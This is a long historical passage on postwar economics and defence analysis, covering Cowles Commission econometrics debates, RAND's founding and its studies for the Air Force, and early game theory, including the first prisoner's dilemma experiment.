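Koopmans relied on this work in his 1947 review of Burns and Mitchell's book on business cycles. Burns and Mitchell had measured how long the swings in many economic series lasted, how big they were and which series turned first. Koopmans compared this to the work of Kepler, who described the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them, but he argued that economists should not wait for a Newton. He said they needed theory even to decide what to measure, and that they already knew a good deal about the motives of consumers and firms and should use it. He added that a new policy might change the pattern that past cycles had followed, and that without a probability model nobody could tell whether an apparent regularity was more than chance.

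Rutledge Vining replied to Koopmans for the National Bureau in 1949. He thought Koopmans was applying the standards of hypothesis testing to a search for hypotheses. Statistical efficiency matters when estimating a known relation, but it is a poor guide to finding which relations exist. Vining also doubted that the theory Koopmans wanted, in which individuals pursue their own advantage and markets combine the results, was a sound enough basis for research. It was largely untested as an account of business cycles, and aggregates might have regularities that nobody would find by starting from individuals.

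The tax example shows that Koopmans was right about policy, because two markets with identical records respond differently to the tax. But the Cowles economists also explored their data. Christ fitted seven different production functions before settling on one, and admitted in a footnote that researchers tend to choose a model after looking at the data. When they do, the usual formulas overstate the certainty of the estimates, because those formulas assume that every restriction came from prior knowledge. This supports Vining's point that the search for hypotheses was a real part of the work and that the Cowles methods offered little guidance on it.

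The quarrel continued. In 1950 Friedman insisted that Mitchell's work was economic theory of the first importance. In 1952 the commission adopted the motto "Theory and Measurement", which Dimand and Rivot hardly see as conciliatory.

### The tests of Klein's model

Klein's model III of the American economy had twelve equations to estimate and three definitions. He fitted it to data from 1921 to 1941. In 1949 Andrew Marshall, a Chicago student who soon moved to RAND, tested it on data from 1946 and 1947. He checked whether each equation's errors in those years were larger than expected from its earlier errors, and whether they were much larger than those of two "naive models". The first naive model predicts that next year's figure will equal this year's. The second predicts that the figure will change by the same amount as it did from last year to this year.

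Three of the twelve equations failed Marshall's tests, and he put two more on probation. The equation for output gave a figure for 1946 that was $61 billion too high (in 1934 prices), when the entire net national product was about $115 billion. The tests were not strict. Christ calculated that an equation would fail the naive comparison only if its errors were about three times as large as the naive model's.

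The equation's predictions of consumer spending were about 15 percent too low in both years. Christ suspected that people's holdings of money were responsible, because the stock of money, adjusted for prices, was by then about twice its highest value between 1921 and 1939. Klein had tried this variable on the interwar data and found no effect, but it had hardly moved in those years except along a smooth trend. Haavelmo had made the general point that a factor with a large potential influence may explain almost nothing in a particular set of data because it happened not to vary.

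Christ revised the model. He added money to the consumption equation, replaced the output equation with a production function, added a wage equation and dropped three equations that nothing else depended on. He then estimated the new model on data that included 1946 and 1947 and used it to predict 1948. Nine of the ten estimated equations fitted 1948 as well as one could expect from their past errors, but the consumption equation again did not.

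The econometric model forecast poorly. Each naive model came closer on 7 of the 13 variables. The econometric model predicted private output of $72.5 billion when the actual figure was $90.3 billion, and repeating the 1947 figure would have given $87.3 billion. It also predicted the wrong direction of change for six variables, including output, employment and consumption. These forecasts came from regressing each variable on predetermined ones. When Christ imposed some of the model's own restrictions on the regressions, which should have made them more precise, the first naive model was more accurate in 15 of 21 comparisons.

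The new estimators did no better than ordinary least squares. Christ estimated eleven equations by both least squares and limited information. For 1948, least squares had clearly smaller errors in four equations and limited information in two, and the errors were about equal in the other five. The limited-information equation for the private wage bill gave $24 billion for 1948, while least squares gave $113 billion and the actual figure was $115 billion. Christ traced the limited-information error to adding 1946 and 1947 to the sample but could not fully explain it. He thought this kind of econometrics would suffer "a severe setback" if slightly incorrect models often led to absurd results, because everyone knew that the models were at least slightly incorrect.

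Least squares may well forecast better, and this would not contradict the theory. It estimates which variables usually move together, which is enough for a forecast as long as the economy works as before. Christ argued that the value of the structural equations would become clear when a new policy changed how the economy worked, since a naive model can only predict that the policy will have no effect.

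Friedman, whose comment appeared with the paper, praised Cowles for testing a hypothesis on data not used to form it, which economists seldom did. But he called Christ's defence an act of faith. He argued that economists had estimated the effects of policy in the model from the same year-to-year changes that it failed to predict, so its failure was a reason to trust it less on policy too. This seems right, because the tax example proves that one needs a structure to predict a tax's effect, but provides no evidence that anybody has found the correct one. Friedman still expected such models to fail, and advised economists to study parts of the economy separately and combine them later.

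Klein thought Christ's data were at fault. They showed real output falling by more than 10 percent from 1946 to 1947, while employment rose by 2.5 million and the index of industrial production rose from 170 to 187. Klein pointed out that his own prewar model had put the national product for 1946 at $121.6 billion, compared with Christ's figure of $115.2 billion. He also built a smaller, six-equation version, which beat both naive models on four of six variables in 1948, though he said that one year proves practically nothing. Christ accepted most of the criticism of his data. He added that the score depended on which variables were counted, because leaving out three that the definitions determine could give the model anywhere from 3 to 6 successes out of 10 against the first naive model.

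One year and some doubtful data are weak grounds for condemning a research program, but the model's defenders had no better forecasting record to offer. Dimand and Rivot argue that the naive comparison goes back to Alfred Cowles's tests of stock market forecasters, whereas the historian Marcel Boumans has suggested that it originated with Friedman. If they are right, the institute's most ambitious project failed to meet a standard set by its first. Dimand and Rivot also cite a later finding that Friedman's own final models of money demand, built with Anna Schwartz, did worse than a simple random walk.

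The question was still open two decades later, when Cooper (1972) asked in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* whether any available model predicted better than a purely mechanical scheme.

### Liu, Lucas and Sims

Under the order condition, whether an equation can be identified depends on how many variables it leaves out. In 1960 Ta-Chung Liu argued that most of the variables left out of equations in large economic models actually belonged in them. Consumer spending, for example, plausibly depends on interest rates, wealth, past income and much else. Model builders omitted such variables because their samples were short or the estimated effects were small, and seldom because theory implied that the effects were zero. With the missing variables restored, an equation that had seemed overidentified might not be identified. Liu advised forecasters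 to regress each variable on all the predetermined ones without imposing the restrictions.

Christ had already provided an example when he discarded one version of his labour equation because it could not be identified alongside the production function in his model. He conceded that he had no theoretical or empirical ground for discarding it.

Robert Lucas's 1976 critique was about policy, as a simplified version of one of his examples shows. Suppose output rises above normal by half a percent for each percentage point of unexpected inflation, and inflation usually fades, so people expect 60 percent of last year's rate. The percentage by which output exceeds normal is then 0.5 times this year's inflation minus 0.3 times last year's, and a regression on past data will estimate those two coefficients. An adviser who trusts them will calculate that steady inflation of 10 percent keeps output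 2 percent above normal forever. But once inflation is steady at 10 percent, people expect 10 percent, so the second coefficient changes from −0.3 to −0.5 and output returns to normal.

The regression coefficients were accurate only under the old policy, like the pedal record on its flat road. Lucas was applying Haavelmo's test of autonomy to the models that Haavelmo's successors had built, and he found that their "structural" equations would not hold when policy changed. Many macroeconomists responded by trying to estimate people's preferences and firms' technology, which they hoped would not change with policy. Haavelmo had warned that economists could never be sure such a search was finished, because any system of relations might follow from a more basic one.

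Christopher Sims went further in 1980 and called the identifying restrictions of large models "incredible", partly because of expectations. Almost anything that helps people predict a price can also affect demand. For example, a frost that damages Brazil's coffee crop could serve as an instrument for estimating American demand for coffee if it affected only supply. The frost doesn't change Americans' taste for coffee, but those who read about it may stock up before the price rises, which shifts demand as well.

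Sims proposed to regress each of a few variables on the past values of all of them, without using theory to exclude any. These vector autoregressions forecast fairly well and summarize how variables move together. Dimand and Rivot see them as a revival of the Burns and Mitchell approach with better statistics. Vector autoregressions still face the identification problem. To estimate what happens when a central bank raises interest rates, a researcher has to separate the bank's decision from everything else that moved rates in the same quarter, which again requires an assumption from outside the data. Such assumptions are usually fewer and easier to see than those in a model like Klein's.

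### What lasted

Identification has lasted best. Liu and Sims used it to attack the Cowles models, and economists of every school now expect an empirical paper to explain what identifies its estimates. Instrumental variables have spread furthest, with labour economists using rules on school-leaving age to estimate how schooling affects earnings, and epidemiologists using genetic variants as instruments for factors such as cholesterol. In most of this work the researcher studies one relation and defends one instrument at length, which is closer to Friedman's advice about studying the parts than to Klein's practice.

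Structural estimation also survived, mostly on a smaller scale. Economists use it to estimate demand and costs in a single industry, and competition authorities use such models to predict how a merger would affect prices. In macroeconomics, Dimand and Rivot observe that the economists who followed Lucas kept the Cowles method of deriving equations from individual choice, even though they shared Friedman's doubts about managing the economy. These ideas count as lasting theory by the three tests in the first section.

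The group's estimators did less well. Two-stage least squares, a simpler method from the 1950s, largely replaced limited-information maximum likelihood, although econometricians later found that the older method works better with instruments that have only a weak effect. Econometricians still disagree about Haavelmo's main lesson. According to Hoover's *Haavelmo's Reception* (2012), some think he cared more about statistical adequacy, meaning whether the probability model fits the data, than about identification by theory, and that the profession has neglected many of his deepest insights.

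Economists gave up the hope that they could write down the structure of a whole economy, estimate it from some twenty annual observations and use it to keep output and employment steady. Governments and central banks built much larger models after Klein's and still run some of them. But the forecasters who use them routinely correct the equations by hand when recent errors look systematic, much as Klein had told Christ a competent forecaster would.

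## RAND from 1946 to 1966

### What the Air Force bought

Andrew Marshall, the Chicago student who tested Klein's model, moved on to RAND, which owed its existence to General Henry Arnold. Arnold commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War and expected long-range missiles to dominate the next war. He wanted scientists to help plan for it but feared they would return to universities and industry as soon as the current war ended. Civil service pay was too low to keep them, and universities were poorly suited to secret work. At the end of September 1945, Franklin Collbohm, an engineer at the Douglas Aircraft Company who also advised Arnold, brought him the company's offer to house a group of civilians.

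According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, Arnold accepted the offer over lunch the next day at an air base near San Francisco. He had $30 million left from his wartime research budget and promised the new group $10 million of it (roughly $180 million at today's prices) to study intercontinental warfare. He meant the money to last a few years, so that nobody would press for early results. Spread over four years, it would come to $2.5 million a year, more than a hundred times what Alfred Cowles promised his commission in 1944.

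The Air Force could request particular studies, but the contract was open-ended. Hounshell quotes its terms, which set up "a continuing program of scientific study and research" to provide "independent objective analyses". RAND could start its own projects and, according to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, could turn down Air Force requests that did not suit its staff. *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), a RAND anniversary volume, adds that the founders wanted RAND to cover nearly everything that concerned the Air Force, with special attention to long-term questions, and to choose its own subjects as far as possible.

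RAND also needed the Air Force to listen. Frank Stanton, who sat on RAND's board, recalled in a Columbia University oral history (2006) that top Air Force officers met with the board from time to time, and that some of the brightest younger officers lived in Santa Monica and took part in the studies. He saw no other way to get anyone to consider the results.

### The separation from Douglas Aircraft

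By 1948 Douglas's managers had decided that RAND was bad for business. The company wanted to sell aircraft to the Air Force, and it looked improper for a bidder to employ the people who advised the buyer. RAND's researchers felt out of place in a firm organized around products. The Air Force's chief of staff approved a separation in February. According to INFORMS, RAND incorporated as a nonprofit on 14 May 1948 and took over the contract on 1 November.

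The Ford Foundation made RAND's separation from its parent company affordable by giving it a large interest-free loan and pledging security for further loans from commercial lenders. RAND could then continue its research and plan its own building in Santa Monica, which INFORMS's *RAND Slideshow* dates to 1952. But the Air Force remained RAND's main source of money until 1962, so the separation did not reduce RAND's dependence on it.

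### John Williams and the divisions

In the first half of 1949, RAND had seven research departments. Missiles, electronics and aircraft together received 62 percent of the research budget, mathematics 12 percent, social science 11, nuclear physics 9 and economics 6. The electronics department spent most of its share on research by outside firms such as RCA and Bell Laboratories.

The mathematics, social science and economics departments had begun as a single section for the "evaluation of military worth". Its assignment was to develop a general theory of how much a weapon or tactic contributes to winning a war. Warren Weaver had worked on this idea while running the government's Applied Mathematics Panel during World War II, but had not turned it into usable tools. Three of his former staff, John Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson, brought the idea to RAND.

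In December 1946 Williams and Helmer met several consultants to settle a research program. Samuel Wilks, a Princeton statistician, wanted to stay close to hard data, such as the number of weapons available, their physical effects and the enemy's countermeasures. He warned that results would become less reliable the further analysts moved from such data. Helmer wanted to develop methods for making decisions under uncertainty and to take human behaviour into account. The group ended up closer to Helmer's position, and Hounshell traces some of RAND's best work to that decision.

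Williams, who had trained as an astronomer, was RAND's fifth employee and became head of mathematics. According to American Heritage, Helmer suggested early in 1947 that RAND needed economists and political scientists as well as engineers, and Williams took up the idea. He persuaded a doubtful Collbohm, then got approval from General Curtis LeMay, RAND's immediate superior in the Air Force. Hounshell found no direct evidence that Williams insisted on including social scientists, and thinks the section had some from the start. Both accounts could be partly right, because employing a few social scientists is a much smaller step than giving them divisions of their own.

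In September 1947 Williams arranged a conference in New York to interest social scientists in RAND's problems. Weaver told them that RAND wanted numerical measures for comparing a gadget, tactic or strategy with the alternatives. That December Williams persuaded John von Neumann, the founder of game theory, to become a part-time consultant.

RAND used many outsiders in this way. The physicists Edward Teller and Luis Alvarez consulted for the nuclear physics department. Richard Bellman, later RAND's best-known mathematician, spent a couple of summers there before he gave up a tenured post at Stanford to join in 1952. Herbert Simon, a professor at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, became a consultant that year and came for several summers. He met Allen Newell of RAND in a laboratory that simulated an air defence centre to study how people and machines worked together under stress. By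 1956 the two had a program that could prove elementary theorems in logic, one of the first in artificial intelligence. The air defence laboratory eventually became so large and routine that RAND turned it into a separate organization.

Rescher, a philosopher who worked at RAND in the 1950s, says in *Early RAND as a Talent Incubator* that nearly all the permanent recruits were between 25 and 35, which made them cheap to hire. RAND hired people first and let them find their own problems, as long as the work had some connection to national security. They had to work in the Santa Monica offices during business hours and were encouraged to keep their doors open. Williams planned the layout of the new building so that an economist could not go far without meeting a physicist or an engineer.

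Rescher remembers this as close to ideal. But Carl Builder, a later RAND analyst who contributed to the anniversary volume, wrote that people with radical ideas often had to get past hostile specialists and nervous management before they could begin arguing with the Air Force.

### Secrecy and publication

Everyone on the research staff needed a security clearance. Bellman had serious trouble with his in the 1950s, and some of his colleagues avoided him while it lasted.

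Atomic research had stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Commission at first refused to clear anyone at RAND for its data, and cleared a few analysts in July 1947 only after LeMay applied pressure. An electronic door separated the physicists from everyone else. Early on, they worked on a paper design for a nuclear-powered bomber, the Percojet, until closer study showed that radiation would probably kill the pilots before they reached the target. After 1950 the commission became the physics department's main funder, and the department gradually lost touch with the rest of RAND.

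Even so, people from different departments could work together on a secret subject. In December 1951, before anyone had tested a hydrogen bomb, Ernst Plesset, the head of physics, asked three colleagues from economics, missiles and social science to help him work out what one would do. Some of the physicists did calculations for them without knowing the project existed. The four estimated that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would destroy the 50 largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Jim Lipp, the head of missiles, nearly vomited at his own figures for Western Europe and left the project after three weeks.

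The mathematicians could publish much more freely. Bellman produced about 250 papers by 1962, most of them in open journals and books. Dantzig wrote more than seventy reports and papers at RAND and published nearly fifty of them openly, although his original paper on the simplex method stayed classified until 1951. Publishing in the journals of their own disciplines helped keep researchers' work up to academic standards and made it easier for them to move between RAND and the universities. Military studies were harder to share. When Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, circulated a 1958 paper on shelters outside the Air Force, one of RAND's research managers was apparently unhappy.

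### How much of the work was military

Rescher estimates that, from 1948 to 1958, about a quarter of RAND's research had little or no immediate bearing on military matters. Time reported in 1966 that Collbohm had put 95 percent of RAND's brainpower into pure military research. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the two sources meant different things by "military".

Hounshell gives no figure for basic research, but his budget shares for 1949 allow a rough check. Mathematics, social science and economics together received 29 percent. If a quarter of the whole budget went to work with little military bearing, and the engineers and physicists did none of it, then such work took up more than four-fifths of those three departments' budgets. That seems too high, since RAND's social scientists studied how the Soviet leadership made decisions, its economists worked on Soviet output and the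 choice of weapons, and Paxson, a mathematician, led a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union.

A quarter is easier to believe as a share of what RAND wrote, because mathematicians produce more papers per dollar than a department that pays RCA to investigate radar. Rescher does speak of a quarter of RAND's "productivity", although he doesn't explain how he measured it. The share also depends a lot on when the work is judged. A method for scheduling Air Force flights is military work when the mathematician starts on it, but may look like pure mathematics ten years later.

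His evidence of RAND's success also needs care. In *Overlooked Costs of War-Related Public Research*, Coyne and Bills (2018) quote his count of some 135 research professionals, about 50 of whom had outstanding careers. RAND already had more than two hundred professionals by 1948, so the 135 cannot be everyone who worked there in the decade. Coyne and Bills reasonably object that we cannot tell from a list of successful people what they would have achieved elsewhere.

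### The strategic bombing study

RAND's most ambitious early project grew out of the wartime success of operations research, in which scientists used records of past operations to improve tactics. Britain's Coastal Command, for example, had set its depth charges to explode 100 feet down, because a submarine usually had about two minutes to dive after sighting an aircraft. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues noticed that pilots couldn't see a submarine at that depth, so they would probably miss it anyway. Pilots could see the submarines they caught by surprise, which were only about 25 feet down. Coastal Command changed the setting to 25 feet and damaged so many more submarines that captured German crews suspected a new explosive.

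Blackett had records of real attacks and a weapon that already existed, and he knew what the pilots were trying to do. Williams argued in 1947 that successes with small parts of warfare justified trying to treat the whole subject in the same way. RAND called this broader approach systems analysis, and Paxson led the first large study of this kind. His team set out to find the best way for the Air Force to bomb the Soviet Union. They finished soon after the United States learned, in September 1949, that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb, and the report is dated 1950.

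The team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike. Their answer was a very large fleet of cheap bombers of a Second World War type, carrying atomic bombs. They also recommended decoys to help hide the bombers from the defenders.

The calculation ignored how little fissile material the United States had for making bombs. To use invented figures, suppose a cheap bomber costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of reaching its target, while a fast one costs $4 million and has an 80 percent chance. For $400 million the Air Force can buy 400 cheap bombers, of which 120 would get through, or 100 fast ones, of which 80 would. The cheap fleet is better if there are enough bombs for every aircraft. But if there are only 100 bombs, and each aircraft carries one, the cheap fleet delivers 30 and the fast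 fleet 80. The 300 cheap bombers without bombs could fly as decoys, but they would have to raise the armed bombers' chances from 30 to 80 percent to match the fast fleet.

Counting only one strike could also bias the result, since a bomber that returns can fly again. And if costs are measured only in dollars, a dead crew counts for no more than the price of training another.

Air Force officers hated the study. Nearly all of them were pilots, and they had hoped that RAND would recommend an aircraft far more advanced than any they had. They were right to reject the recommendation, though some of their reaction probably came from a love of fast aeroplanes. Paxson's team had left out the number of weapons available, which was one of the hard facts that Wilks had wanted the analysts to start from in 1946. Examining 400,000 combinations didn't help, because the omission affected all of them.

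RAND reviewed its methods at length and then tried again with a large study of air defence, completed in 1951. That study also failed to produce a workable general approach. The managers concluded that RAND should stop doing broad analyses in this field and instead pick out component problems where the benefit might be large. Charles Hitch, the head of economics, called this "suboptimization" and believed that it got around the specification problem, the difficulty of saying what the analysts should optimize.

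The failed bombing study contributed to two tools that outlasted it. The study needed more computing power than anyone could then supply, which encouraged RAND to build its own computer, the JOHNNIAC. According to INFORMS, the study also partly motivated Bellman's work on dynamic programming, a method for planning decisions in stages.

Some of RAND's economists went further and doubted that any analyst could choose the best weapon for ten years ahead, because nobody could foresee what engineers would discover in the meantime. With Collbohm's encouragement, a small group under Burton Klein (not the Cowles economist) studied how several weapons and other technologies had actually developed. Klein argued in *Fortune* in 1958 that American military research suffered from too much central direction. Most people were then calling for more of it, after the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial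 satellite.

### The overseas bases study

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. Its jet bombers had a short range, so many had to be stationed near the Soviet Union to reach their targets. Air Force planners assumed they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers before it hit. They expected RAND to give them a list of bases that would make the American strike as effective as possible.

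Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, led the study. He asked which bombers would still be able to fly if the Soviets attacked first. Bombers based close to the Soviet Union did badly by this measure, because an attack could destroy them on the ground with little or no warning. His team recommended keeping the bombers mostly in the United States, refuelling them in the air, and protecting the essential parts of the bases. Many officers disliked this too, because it meant abandoning or strengthening existing Air Force bases. The team argued its case aggressively and mostly won. Refuelling in the air became routine, and American strategists came to think of deterrence as the ability to strike back after an attack.

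Time credited a RAND study of overseas bases with saving $1 billion a year. This figure is a weak basis for judging Wohlstetter's study, because the article may refer to later work. It described the threat as Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which did not exist in 1951.

The bases study was narrower than Paxson's, as Hitch recommended. It concerned bombers that the Air Force already had or had ordered, and officers could follow the argument without trusting a huge calculation. But if Wohlstetter had accepted this narrow question as the Air Force put it, he could have found the best bases for a first strike and left the bombers exposed. He did well largely because he addressed the specification problem and chose a better objective, which might have been difficult under an ordinary contract for a list of sites.

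Hounshell warns that historians have paid too much attention to this study. RAND also succeeded with another limited problem. In 1954 Bruno Augenstein compared missiles with bombers, using secret data that suggested the hydrogen bomb would be lighter and more powerful than expected. Missiles were too inaccurate to be much use with ordinary atomic bombs, but a hydrogen bomb could destroy a target even if the missile landed some distance away. His report influenced the government committee that recommended building an intercontinental missile at once.

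### The break with the Air Force

The Air Force relied heavily on RAND by the end of the 1950s, and Collbohm knew it. In 1962 the Secretary of the Air Force, Eugene Zuckert, was under pressure from Congress to spend less on consultants and tried to rein RAND in. Collbohm told him that the Air Force could give RAND what it wanted or close it down immediately. Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, listened to Collbohm for over an hour and then accepted the old terms, "with a gun at our head", as he reported.

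RAND's growing influence elsewhere in the Pentagon did more harm to its relationship with the Air Force. Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and hired several RAND researchers. He made Hitch his comptroller, and Hitch's textbook on the economics of defence, written with Roland McKean, became something like a manual for the department. McNamara also adopted a budgeting system that RAND had designed for the Air Force, which had rejected it. Air Force officers now had to justify their requests to civilians who had learned their methods at the Air Force's expense. McNamara's office also began to pay for RAND studies, and the results often went against what the Air Force wanted.

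The Air Force felt that RAND had gone to work for the other side, and it began building up its own systems analysis so that it would need RAND less. Having a second patron had made RAND less dependent on the Air Force, but it had also damaged the trust that made the original contract so generous. In July 1966 RAND's trustees voted to end its exclusive focus on military research and take up social problems as well.

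Collbohm, who had led RAND from the beginning, announced that same year, at 59, that he would retire at the end of the year. His successor was Henry Rowen, an economist who had left RAND for McNamara's Pentagon and then moved to the federal budget office. Rowen pushed hard for work on domestic policy, and by the late 1970s RAND was spending as much on that as on national security.

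## Game theory and dynamic programming at RAND, 1948 to 1960

### Opponents who react

Many of the problems RAND's mathematicians studied in the late 1940s involved an opponent who was also trying to make the best choice. A fighter pilot closing on a bomber and the bomber's gunner must each decide when to fire. A submarine commander hides where searchers seem least likely to look. These are two-person zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and John von Neumann had proved the central theorem about them in 1928. A single nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union also looked like such a game, played once, and Hounshell gives this as a reason for RAND's early hopes for game theory.

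To illustrate the theorem, suppose an attacker can bomb either a factory worth 3 or a depot worth 1, and the defender can protect only one of them. A bomb destroys an unprotected target and does nothing to a protected one. A defender who always protects the factory will lose the depot every time, losing a value of 1. The defender does better by choosing at random, protecting the factory three times in four and the depot otherwise. Bombing the factory then succeeds one time in four and bombing the depot succeeds three times in four, so the average loss is 0.75 either way. The attacker can guarantee the same 0.75 by bombing the factory one time in four, at random, and the depot otherwise.

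Von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem that every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value, like the 0.75 here. One player can guarantee an average payoff of at least that value, and the other can hold it to no more. As Takami explains it, the payoff is the same whichever player goes first, provided both can choose at random.

In *Games and Simulations*, Dalkey (1964) recalled that this model appealed to people at RAND because it was the first that seemed to suit a conflict, where an enemy controls some of the variables, and because its solution was safe. A commander could announce the odds beforehand and lose nothing, as long as the particular choice stayed secret. But a safe strategy may waste opportunities. If the defender foolishly protects the depot every time, an attacker who keeps to the minimax odds still averages 0.75, when bombing the factory every time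 would yield 3.

Game theorists at RAND often studied duels. Suppose two people with one bullet each walk towards each other, becoming more accurate as they get closer. If they can hear each other fire, anyone who misses will lose, because the other can wait until a hit is certain. A shooter who fires first wins with probability *a*, their own accuracy, and one who lets the opponent fire first wins with probability 1 − *b*, where *b* is the opponent's accuracy. Each should wait until *a* + *b* = 1, so two equally good shots should fire when each has an even chance of hitting. If the guns are silent, planning to fire at a fixed moment is risky, because an opponent who guessed it could fire just before. If accuracy rises steadily from 0 to 1 for both, each should hold fire until accuracy reaches one-third and then pick a moment at random, with earlier moments more likely.

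Rufus Isaacs studied pursuit games at RAND in the early 1950s. In his best-known game, the driver of a fast car with a wide turning circle tries to run down a pedestrian who is slower but can turn instantly. The car could also represent a missile. Isaacs worked out how the driver and the pedestrian should move at every moment, but his book on these games came out only in 1965.

### Nash and Shapley at Princeton and RAND

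Marchionatti (2024), in *The Development of the Theory of Games at Princeton*, names Princeton and RAND as the two main centres of game theory in the twenty years after the war. They had many people in common. The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker and several of his students, including John Nash and Lloyd Shapley, also worked for RAND.

Nash did his most important work as a graduate student at Princeton, before he first came to RAND in the summer of 1950. He dropped the zero-sum assumption and allowed any number of players. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomize. Roughly, he considered the best replies to each combination of strategies and used a fixed-point theorem to show that some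 combination is a best reply to itself. In a two-person zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are the minimax ones. Other games may have several equilibria that give the players quite different payoffs, or a single equilibrium that every player dislikes.

The Shapley value belongs to both places. Shapley had worked at RAND before he went to Princeton for his doctorate, and RAND issued his paper on the value in 1952, a year before it appeared in a Princeton volume. The value applies to games in which players can form groups and make binding agreements. Let *v*(*S*) be what a group *S* can earn by itself. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time, in random order, and that each receives whatever they add to the earnings of those already there. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. For *n* players, the value for player *i* is

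φᵢ = Σ [*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, and *s* is the number of players in *S*.

Suppose one person owns a left glove and two others each own a right glove. A pair sells for 1, and single gloves are worthless. The three can arrive in six orders. In four of them, the owner of the left glove arrives second or third and completes a pair. In the other two, the owner of the left glove arrives first, and the next person to arrive completes the pair. The owner of the left glove therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and each owner of a right glove gets 1/6.

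Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of the shares in each. These conditions make the value attractive as a standard of fairness, but it is less convincing as a forecast. In a real market, the two owners of right gloves might undercut each other until the owner of the left glove had nearly everything.

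Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik soon applied the value to voting. If three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats, any two of them have a majority, so each has a third of the power. Accountants have since used the value to divide shared costs, and machine-learning engineers use it to divide credit for a model's prediction among its inputs.

### The first prisoner's dilemma

In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, two mathematicians at RAND, tested whether people would play the equilibrium of a game that was not zero-sum. They picked a game in which the equilibrium paid badly. Their players were Armen Alchian, an economist, and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department. The two played a hundred rounds and communicated only their choices. These were the payoffs in cents, with Alchian's first:

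| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Each player earns more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of that round. Over a hundred rounds, mutual defection would pay Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, whereas constant cooperation would pay Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Later that year Tucker made up the story that gave the game its name. In it, two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed.

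Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78. Both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65, far from the equilibrium but also well short of full cooperation. According to a 2013 Econlib account, Williams was the first to try cooperating, Alchian was slow to join in, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

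Dresher and Flood took this as evidence against Nash's theory. They thought a principle of splitting the difference would explain such results better, and Flood applied it to bargains such as the sale of a used car in his 1958 report, *Some Experimental Games*. They also printed Nash's reply, which Roth quotes in full. Nash said that the players had really played one long game with many moves, in which a strategy includes how to react to the other player's moves. Strictly, constant defection was still the only equilibrium. But Nash said that strategies in which each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good, were "very nearly at equilibrium", and would be exactly so if the game had no fixed end.

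Against an opponent who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, Alchian does best over a hundred rounds by defecting only in the last, which raises his earnings from 50 cents to only 50½. Williams can raise his from $1 to $1.01 in the same way. If each round is instead followed by another with probability *c*, Alchian can cooperate throughout and expect ½/(1 − *c*) cents, or defect and get 1 cent now and nothing afterwards. He does at least as well by cooperating if *c* is at least 1/2. Williams can expect 1/(1 − *c*) cents from cooperating, or defect and get 2 cents now and ½ cent in every later round, so he does at least as well by cooperating if *c* is at least 2/3.

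The case for constant defection works backwards from a known last round. Nobody can retaliate after round 100, so both players defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then too, and so on back to the first round. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* calls this an unresolved paradox. Nash thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to follow the reasoning all the way back, and expected cooperation with some aggression near the end. He was surprised only that the two men had earned so little, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational."

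One pair of colleagues playing for pennies could not settle the question. Nash suggested rotating the players and hiding their opponents' choices until the end, which would remove the effect of repetition. RAND was still discussing the matter ten years later. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) noted that recent experiments had found little cooperation even in repeated games. He attributed the conflicting results mainly to differences in method between economists and psychologists.

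Later experiments mostly support Nash's reply. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had students play 60-second games and varied only how often they could change their choices. With a single choice, cooperation almost disappeared. With eight choices, both players cooperated about 30 percent of the time, and when they could switch at any moment, the median rate was about 90 percent in most versions of the game. When players can react quickly, defecting early lowers the defector's total payoff and defecting late adds little to it. Strict equilibrium analysis still predicts constant defection in a game with a fixed end, so its prediction was wrong here, as it was in 1950.

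The theory of endlessly repeated games has the opposite weakness of allowing too many outcomes. The folk theorem, as economists call it, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, constant defection and many patterns in between, so the payoffs alone are not enough to predict what two particular people will do.

### The Santa Monica seminar

In the summer of 1952, the Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan sponsored a seminar on experiments in decision-making. They held it in Santa Monica so that RAND's game theorists and experimenters could take part. The resulting book contains nineteen papers, including some by Jacob Marschak, Gerard Debreu and Roy Radner from the Cowles circle.

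In one of the papers, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, Nash and Evar Nering report bargaining experiments. Several people played each game, forming coalitions and agreeing on how to divide the winnings, and were paid in proportion to their scores. In some games the experimenters hid the players' identities and allowed only a few kinds of bid and reply, because nobody had a theory of unrestricted negotiation. They compared the outcomes with several predictions, including the Shapley value and Nash's equilibrium, and found mixed support. Players in symmetric games often just split the money equally. In the freer games, talkative players tended to join more coalitions, an effect none of the theories covered.

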